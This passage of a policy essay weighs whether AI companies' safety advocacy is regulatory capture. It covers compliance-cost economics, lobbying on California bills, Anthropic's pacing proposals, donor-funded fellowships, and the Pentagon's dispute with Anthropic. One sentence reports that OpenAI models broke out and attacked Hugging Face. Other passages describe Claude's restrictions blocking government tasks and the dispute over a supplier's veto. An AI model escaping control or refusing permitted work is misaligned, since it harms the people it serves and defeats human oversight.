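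Suppose both firms made a 20% profit before the law. Compliance wipes out the small firm's $2 million profit and reduces the large firm's from $2 billion to $1.998 billion. If the small firm closes and its customers move to the large one, the large firm earns 20% on another $10 million of revenue, and that $2 million exactly covers its compliance bill. If a second small rival closes and its customers also move, the large firm earns more than it did before the law. A large firm with a few such rivals should therefore favour the law even if it thinks the law is useless.

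If the law exempts firms below $500 million in revenue, the small firm pays nothing and stays open, while the large firm pays $2 million and gains no customers. On competitive grounds alone, the large firm should now oppose the law, though only mildly. It keeps a slight advantage over medium-sized rivals, since a firm with $600 million in revenue pays 0.33% of it, about 17 times the large firm's share. But that firm's $2 million payment comes out of a profit of $120 million, so it is unlikely to put the firm out of business.

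The example leaves out delay, which can matter more than money. A three-month wait for approval could bankrupt a startup with four months' cash but is only a nuisance to a company with billions in the bank. The example also treats every compliance cost as fixed, although testing costs rise with the number and power of the models.

There is some evidence from outside AI that a rule can favour large firms whether or not they asked for it. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites when the EU began enforcing its data protection law in 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of such suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of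 the year, though it persisted in advertising.

### From Andreessen to Sacks

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. He also asked senators not to burden smaller companies and open-source developers. Still, a market leader asking for licensing is close to what Stigler described.

Three weeks later Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's model to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy society. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from startups and open-source competition. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and as a precedent he cites the banking reforms after 2008, which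 were supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". By his account, the biggest banks are now bigger.

Andreessen also suspects that people paid by universities or think tanks to warn about AI are bootleggers. By that standard he is one too, since his firm profits when the startups it has invested in grow without regulation. The theory applies to people who oppose a rule as well as to those who want it, though his financial interest doesn't make his argument wrong.

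In *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, his opening statement at a Senate Commerce Committee session in July 2024, Senator Cruz described what he called "a tale as old as time: regulatory capture". In his account, rich AI entrepreneurs "hype up" their inventions as uniquely dangerous. Their companies then place former employees in the executive branch and Congress to write the rules, and they applaud the new bureaucracy. Cruz named no company or employee. Vice President JD Vance has since raised a similar suspicion about incumbents that ask for safety rules.

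In the same speech, Cruz promoted his Take It Down Act, which makes online platforms remove fake sexual images of real people when a victim complains. Complying with the act also has fixed costs, but Cruz called it "a tailored solution to a real problem". His objection to AI safety rules therefore depends on his view that the dangers they address are "all theoretical", and the economics of compliance can't show whether he is right.

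David Sacks directed the charge at Anthropic. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, published an essay about his fear of AI systems that their makers do not fully understand. Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, replied with his accusation of "fear-mongering" and said Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported.

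Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and had backed California's SB 53 only because Congress had failed to produce one. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". He compared such rules to labels on food, medicine and aircraft, and asked, "Why not AI?" In a statement that month, Amodei said that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

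Both men's positions follow from what they expect of AI. According to Albergotti, Sacks thinks the predictions of doom have failed and a competitive market is delivering gradual improvements. Someone who believes this will look for another reason why a well-informed company keeps sounding alarmed, and commercial interest is the obvious one. Clark thinks AI may learn to improve itself, which would be enough to explain the alarm.

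### What the companies did

If large AI companies want safety rules to keep out competitors, they should support such rules when legislators propose them. Three proposals from 2024 and 2025 offer a way to test this. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have imposed the heaviest duties. SB 53, its successor, mainly requires disclosure. The third, a 2025 proposal by Republicans in Congress, would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

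| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Did not endorse it; said after it passed that it could "live with it" | Had asked the White House for federal rules that override state ones |
| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it | Lobbied for it |
| Meta | Opposed it, citing harm to open-source AI | Did not endorse it; welcomed it after Newsom signed | Lobbied for it |
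| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Endorsed it | Opposed it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Campaigned against it | Criticised it as a risk to startups | Supported it |

The entries for Google and Meta on the ban come from a June 2025 Financial Times report that lobbyists for both companies, among others, were urging senators to pass it.

Google and Meta are the richest companies in the table and could most easily have absorbed the costs, yet they opposed the strict bill and lobbied for the ban. OpenAI's conduct also fits poorly with the plan Andreessen suspected in 2023. By May 2025, Altman was telling Cruz's committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In the third step Cruz described, the companies applaud, but OpenAI and others opposed SB 1047 within weeks of his speech.

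Only Anthropic took the side that Sacks's theory requires, and it was much smaller than Google or Meta at the time, so a fixed cost would have been a greater burden for it than for them. Anthropic would have gained an advantage only over even smaller companies, which SB 53 exempts from its main duties.

Anthropic's support for SB 1047 was also lukewarm. In July 2024 it asked legislators to remove the state's power to penalise developers before any harm occurred, and to drop a planned new agency. A company that wanted the bill to keep out competitors would be unlikely to ask for changes that weakened it. Legislators made many of the changes, and Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

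Capture could explain Anthropic's record in a subtler way. In the New York Times in June 2025, Amodei argued against the ten-year ban, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", and asked for a national transparency standard instead. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies voluntarily. A law requiring everybody to do the same would require little extra work from Anthropic, while a rival that has never written such a policy would have to start from scratch. The exemptions limit this advantage too, because the rivals that would have to catch up are other large companies.

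Andreessen Horowitz opposed rules whose thresholds exempted most of the startups it invests in. It had reason to, because many startups build on open models from companies like Meta, and a law that discourages Meta from releasing a model affects them too. Its position is consistent with both concern for small firms and wanting to protect its investments.

### Capture through weak rules

Companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. Kevin Wei and three co-authors studied this in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) by interviewing 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes would count as capture in the United States, which companies were seeking influence, and how.

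The experts worried mainly that companies' influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda for policymakers' discussions. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over the information officials receive.

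Seventeen interviews can show what specialists feared early in the debate, but not how much influence companies had, and American politics has changed a great deal since. Still, the pattern in the table is much closer to what these experts feared than to what Andreessen feared.

Lobbying has grown since then. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Each spent roughly $3 million in 2025, while Meta spent about $26 million. Both sides of the argument have put larger sums into election campaigns. The disclosures list the bills that lobbyists discussed but not which side they took, so the rising totals are evidence of more lobbying but give little evidence of what the companies lobbied for.

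### Open-weight models

A commercial motive is easiest to see in the dispute over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so anyone can run and modify them. Anthropic sells access to closed models that run on servers it controls or rents. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model that can run on two desktop computers. In *Patience on AI*, Patience (2026) argues that such models "don't need to win market share to set the price". A customer who can run a free model for the cost of the hardware won't pay much more for a closed one unless it is clearly better.

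Open-weight models therefore threaten Anthropic's business roughly as margarine threatened that of butter producers. In August 2026, Sacks wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize".

Amodei had already replied to this kind of criticism in the post that started that exchange, which Kahn describes. He wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" but also address their particular dangers. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing. But he said open models solve only part of that problem, since somebody still has to pay for the computers. He also said Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

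A rule written for safety and one written to shield large companies from competition might have the same text, so they are hard to tell apart. A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for misuse and switch the model off, but a company that has published the weights can do neither, and users can remove the safeguards. A duty to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model would follow directly from the safety concern, but it would also make open release nearly impossible. Open developers can still test a model before release, so rules that rely on testing would leave more of the room Amodei says he wants.

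### The call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and that OpenAI's models had broken out and attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction.

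The antitrust concern is with the second step. Competitors who agree to release products more slowly are restricting output, and each can save money without losing its place to the others. Amodei meant to reassure readers when he wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a regulator would want to ask about that claim.

He also acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging". American courts have heard safety arguments for restricting competition before. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected the public from unsafe buildings and bridges.

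Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily and to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He also said that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies to "agree not to build it". But antitrust law might forbid such an agreement between the two leading competitors.

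Anthropic's market position had also changed since 2025. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was now winning the race it wanted to slow, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Kahn puts its revenue that August at an annual rate of $65 billion, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. Limiting the speed of AI development suits a company in the lead better than one trying to catch up. Karpf, who wants AI regulated, concluded that the industry shouldn't police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

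Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also saw a commercial side to the call, and suggested that a costly race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Sacks went further, suggesting that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose exit had set off the new interest in regulation, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Sacks's claim requires evidence of a hidden plan, while Karpf's argument relies only on public facts about who is ahead.

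### Liability or approval

Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. An approval system requires a developer to satisfy a regulator before releasing a model, while liability lets it release the model when it likes and makes it pay damages if the model injures somebody. Small firms don't have to wait for approval or pay a fixed cost, so liability avoids the problem in the $2 million example. In *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, the conservative columnist Strom (2026) also prefers liability. He concedes that there is a "kernel of truth" in the fears, and thinks liability would curb recklessness far better than government rules.

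Liability works well for ordinary accidents and poorly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage each year. The expected harm is $1 million a year, and a company with billions in assets has a reason to spend up to that amount on prevention. A company with assets of $10 million can lose at most $10 million, so its expected loss is $10,000 a year, and liability gives it a hundredth of the incentive it should have. A law could make developers buy insurance, but premiums would bring back a cost that small firms struggle to meet.

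Amodei wants both regulation and liability. In his November essay, he says regulation should not weaken existing liability: "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted with approval in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Sacks had accused the companies in September of wanting an approval process that "supersedes" product liability, and Amodei's text contradicts him on this point. An industry that had captured its regulator would normally want regulatory approval to block lawsuits, since that protection is among the most valuable things a government can give a company. The European Union also uses both regulation and liability. From 9 December 2026, it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means an injured person need not prove negligence, and its AI Act will still apply.

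### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's plan

Amodei had asked in June 2026 for mandatory testing of models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The confidential bill that leaked in October was Anthropic's attempt to turn that proposal into law. "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," a spokesperson said, Bot Mutiny reported.

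Critics on two sides then accused Anthropic of serving itself. Sacks objected that the bill covered too many companies. It classed models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train as frontier models, and he warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Safety advocates thought the bill was too lenient. Hashim wrote that it read like "Anthropic's business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, made the same criticism of the heavy burden of proof the bill placed on a government that wanted to block a model.

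These complaints are compatible. A bill that imposed paperwork on many small developers but made it very hard to stop a leading model would be close to what a captured legislature might pass. This draft is the most substantial evidence for the charge against Anthropic.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said the draft translated existing ideas for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Its risk thresholds came from California law. He wrote that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but that the standard of proof must not be "so high that the power never gets used". He promised clearer language on what states could still regulate. Mowshowitz was unpersuaded, partly because the government might have to rely solely on an evaluator chosen by the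 company to learn what went on inside the company.

Amodei's next proposal, published on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), was stricter. He outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and a more general pacing of the frontier. He also wrote that federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states could exceed, whereas the October draft would have overridden most state laws on frontier AI. Because Congress would set the limits, the plan depends less on a private agreement among competitors than the September one did.

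Sacks still called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen reported that, besides complaining about fixed costs, he said it would not work for "the long tail of small custom models", meaning the many specialised models that ordinary businesses now adapt for their own use. Embedded evaluators would be absurd for a company that has adjusted a small model to sort invoices, but whether the plan would require them there depends on the threshold.

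Sacks has a good point about the threshold. Leading models now take about 10²⁷ operations to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, so a threshold of 10²⁵ covers models trained with a hundredth as much computing, roughly the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more companies that are nowhere near the frontier. Safety advocates can answer that developers now get far more capability from the same amount of computing, so a model at that scale may be much more dangerous than GPT-4 was. A revenue exemption like California's would address most of Sacks's objection.

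Other safety advocates thought Amodei had asked for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international deal. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A policy designed to benefit AI companies would also stop short of a pause, since a company can't profit from a rule that closes it, but most people who reject a pause have no AI company to protect.

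### What capture explains

Regulatory capture is most convincing as an explanation for the timing and design of some recent proposals. Anthropic asked for a slowdown once it was ahead, its October draft would have been easier on leading companies than the FRONTIER Act, and OpenAI returned to the idea of binding limits after opposing approval requirements in 2025. But the Hugging Face attack happened in the meantime, and it gave a company reason to change its mind whether it was worried about safety or seeking an advantage.

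The theory fits the years before 2026 less well, because the richest companies fought the rules that should have protected them and a smaller competitor supported one that exempted startups. It also explains little about employees' views. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones, which would be unlikely to help their companies defend a market position.

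Anthropic may also have a commercial motive unrelated to keeping rivals out. Amodei writes that many of its recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says customers sometimes choose Anthropic for the same reason. By his account, then, safety helps Anthropic compete for staff and sales. He presents this as a way to make rivals copy good practices, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thinks it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

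A reputation for safety gives Anthropic a reason to talk about danger even when no law is in prospect, and to keep its promises where outsiders can check them. It gives the company much less reason to want rules that burden startups, because many startups are its customers. The exception is a startup that offers a cheap open-weight substitute for Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic's commercial interest is therefore hardest to separate from its stated fears when the rules concern open weights.

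## Is "safety" a pretext for the aims of donors or foreign governments?

An AI company's financial interest in a safety rule is usually visible in its accounts. It is harder to tell what a philanthropist gains by funding safety work, and critics have suspected bad motives. Senator Cruz and others say that a small group of rich donors, mostly linked to effective altruism, placed staff in government and wrote policy there in the name of safety.

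"Safety" would be a pretext only if donors talked about catastrophe but secretly wanted something else. The evidence for this charge varies in what it could prove. Disclosed funding is ordinary philanthropy, even if people dislike the cause. Undisclosed influence is a problem for democratic accountability, but the people who have it may still mean what they say.

### Open Philanthropy and the fellows

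Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that the foundation was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the article in Fortune's AI newsletter and described the foundation as "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

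The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowships. The nonprofit trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find government or think-tank posts for a year or two. Its founders thought lawmakers were struggling to keep up with new technology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy provided the first $2.9 million, as the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported.

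Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the foundation was separate from Horizon and denied that it had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows, according to The New American, a conservative magazine. Levine also said that Horizon had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until it could set up its own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. Even without choosing the fellows, a donor could advance its aims by funding a programme that attracts people who already share its worries.

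Cruz raised the issue in a July 2024 letter to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The White House had announced that agencies had completed every task due within 180 days of Biden's executive order, yet they had hired only 150 people into AI jobs. Cruz asked who had done the work. He suspected that agencies had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to the government while still paying them. But he also listed other ways agencies could have managed, such as pausing projects or giving existing staff extra duties, and he had no evidence to rule those out.

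His claim about secrecy was better supported. Agencies do not have to report these loans of staff to the government's central personnel office, so outsiders can struggle to learn who is working where and who pays them.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes a loan of staff to the White House, details of which emerged only through a freedom of information request. Jason Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $97 million, almost all of its funding, from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Matheny then joined the Biden White House and used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, a CSET colleague, to work on AI policy. Buchanan helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged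 the Trump administration to keep those controls.

Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers covered his salary. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. National security hawks also wanted chip controls, so the policy is poor evidence of donor influence.

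Donors outside effective altruism have also paid for government staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and a heavy investor in AI, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Cruz also cites this case, complaining that the office was working on "algorithmic discrimination". That subject is far from the catastrophes that worry most effective altruists in the field.

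### RAND's part in the executive order

Matheny became chief executive of RAND after leaving the White House. In December 2023 Bordelon reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting Biden's order. Cruz relied on that article in his letter to RAND, which the Senate Commerce Committee released. According to his summary of the article, RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, the part on safety.

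Cruz described RAND's connections at length. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the potential risks of advanced AI. Matheny sat on Horizon's board and, when Biden signed the order, was one of five members of a trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday told Politico that the organisation had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes another part of his reply, in which he described RAND's job as researching critical topics and then sharing the results. But according to the conservative site Liberty Nation, an AI researcher told Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation" by proposing key provisions itself when it could have helped the White House draft its own.

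Officials who ask for help drafting a policy still decide its purpose, though they may lose some of that control if the helper also supplies the ideas. But RAND had made its proposals in public. Jeff Alstott, who directed its technology and security policy centre, gave six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. Cruz says the order adopted all six.

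Anyone could read what RAND wanted, and much of the funding was also disclosed. Open Philanthropy listed its grants to RAND on its own website, which Cruz cites. But outsiders could not see which passages of the order RAND had drafted. That is a fair complaint, and a public record of outside drafting would have answered it.

### What the money can show

A billionaire who fears an AI catastrophe would probably fund work to prevent one whether or not the fear is well founded. The fact that such a person has paid for fellowships is therefore almost no evidence of whether the danger is real. Nor does it show a hidden aim, since a sincere donor would be expected to do the same. To show one, critics need other evidence, such as a donor who privately dismisses the danger, or grantees who drop a safety proposal when it threatens the donor's investments.

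In early 2021, Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Cruz goes too far when he calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", because the foundation's money comes mostly from his Facebook fortune. But Moskovitz had a conflict of interest, whatever he believed, because he paid for AI policy work while owning part of an AI company. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

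The timing counts against the idea that the investment explains the philanthropy, because Open Philanthropy was funding CSET by 2019, before Anthropic existed. The content of the policy counts against it too. Section 4 of the executive order, where RAND had most influence, deals mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. People who said they feared catastrophes helped write these rules, so the content fits their stated aim better than a hidden one.

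The more serious objection is about whose concerns policymakers hear. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often back people who already agree with them, but reports the view that this still gives rich people's preferences more weight in policy debates. If an agency has few experts and a foundation helps supply more, the agency will probably hear a lot about the risks that the foundation takes seriously. People who care more about other harms can object without accusing anyone of lying. Cruz's request to Raimondo for the names, duties and written agreements of all borrowed staff was a sensible response to this problem, even though he attached it to a much larger theory.

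### The foreign-agent request

The allegation of foreign influence led to a formal request in November 2024, when Cruz wrote to Attorney General Garland to ask whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). Failing to register when required is illegal.

Cruz quotes the two-part legal test in the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement. A person or group must take orders or requests from a foreign principal, or do work that such a principal controls or largely pays for. It must also engage in political activities in the United States for that principal. The act defines those activities broadly, as anything meant to influence a federal agency or any section of the public on American policy.

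The Centre's work easily fits the second part. Cruz said it had sent comments to federal agencies, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied policymakers in Washington. It was also co-hosting a San Francisco conference with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

The argument is therefore mostly about who directed and controlled the Centre's American branch. Cruz wrote that the branch was "merely a shell subsidiary" with a virtual office, and that most of its officers and directors were foreign citizens. *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes his theory as one of foreign control. Such control might be enough to bring the branch under FARA, since a foreign principal can be an organisation as well as a government. But it would show only that the Centre's British office ran its American one.

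Cruz's larger claim was that European governments were regulating inside the United States. To support it, he would need to show that a government directed the Centre's work or paid for most of it. He mentioned the conference and the Centre's "research collaborations" with the British institute, but collaborators can influence each other without one directing the other.

Cruz also suspected a hidden aim. He wrote that the Centre "purports to address risks from AI" but seemed to focus on left-wing social policy, because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks. But the Centre had published that list itself. Its influence on American guidance was not secret either, since his evidence for it was several citations of the Centre in a NIST draft on misuse.

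A spokesperson told FedScoop that the Centre was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate fully with the authorities if required (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*). Cruz had asked for the Justice Department's records by 12 December 2024, and the department did not immediately respond to FedScoop's questions. His letter was a request for information and did not establish whether the Centre had broken the law.

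Cruz also complained that the Biden administration had not given Congress the text of its April 2024 agreement with Britain to align their methods for evaluating AI models. If he was right, legislators had good reason to ask for it, whether or not they approved of working with the British.

### Hegseth and Anthropic

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of using effective altruism as a cover for seizing power over the military. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what led to the accusation.

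American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The company's terms for military users always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

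Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. If the company did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

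On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a "Radical Left AI company". About an hour later Hegseth posted a statement on X. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders were "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and that their "true objective" was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

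Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). It said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. It called mass domestic surveillance "a violation of fundamental rights". It added that, to its knowledge, neither exception had affected a single government mission.

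The argument about weapons is a safety argument in the engineering sense, because a machine might kill the wrong people. The public argument about surveillance is mainly about rights, and counts as safety only in the broad sense. In private, Amodei had told the department that Claude was not safe for either purpose. A critic could fairly say that, on surveillance, "safety" concealed a political value, but Anthropic named that value in its public statement. Hegseth also appealed to safety, writing that Anthropic's terms would never outweigh "the safety, the readiness, or the lives of American troops".

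Hegseth gave no evidence in his post that effective altruism was behind the two limits. In a discussion titled *Department of War* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wrote of having "never been more proud" of the movement, while another pointed out that Anthropic had no objection in principle to autonomous weapons and only thought the technology was not ready. Many outsiders, including retired senior officers, Catholic theologians and the American Civil Liberties Union, later filed court briefs supporting Anthropic. Some may have cared more about the government's methods than about Anthropic's limits, but the company's position did not depend on one movement.

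The accusation about a veto is better supported. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its limits. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection. Officials who answer to voters can reasonably refuse to ask a supplier for permission in the middle of a war. But Anthropic was not hiding its demand, since the limits were in its contract terms from the start.

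### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. It argued that the administration was using "national security" as a pretext to punish it for its views on AI safety. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

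The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum written after Trump's and Hegseth's posts. In it, the government warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found that the company had no access to the model once the department was using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar AI models. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", in violation of the First Amendment.

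The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. He noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Lin had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

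The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the two laws. The law before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law before the appeals court covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it, which is easier to apply to an American company that limits what its product will do. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

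The appeals court's ruling left Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts in place, although Lin had struck down the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The department was already fast-tracking a switch to other companies' models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

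## Does the word "safety" draw attention from present harms and help the companies?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of using talk of safety as a cover for political power. Critics on the left are more likely to call such talk good marketing. They say that AI companies and the researchers around them talk about a future machine that might escape human control, while the public loses sight of the people AI already harms, such as job applicants rejected by a biased model. The warnings may also help sales, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful.

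The charge combines two claims, that the word "safety" draws attention from present harms and that it helps the companies. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Both can be true without anyone lying, because sincere researchers can draw attention from present harms and a company can profit from a fear that its staff really feel.

### Safety as a community

In a 2023 essay that Cruz cited in his letter to RAND, Chen asked whether AI safety might be a community rather than a concept, a question he borrowed from a then-forthcoming paper. He described a well-funded, well-connected group that increasingly sets the terms of debate. Some of its members, according to critics he cited, have a business stake in the spread of AI. Others are true believers in effective altruism who think only they can secure humanity's future.

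Chen's fear about the word itself comes from the history of policing. The political scientist Naomi Murakawa describes how the Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from white mobs and defined it as freedom from "lawless violence", which implied that some violence was lawful. Reformers ended up arguing about whether the police had followed procedure, and the government modernised police forces that later filled American prisons. Chen predicts that "safe AI" will similarly end in audits, and a company that passed them would have official approval for the practices he objects to.

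Part of that prediction has come true, since California's SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish documents. But Chen doesn't show that campaigners would have won stronger limits with a different word. The EU's AI Act names safety among its aims and still bans some uses of AI.

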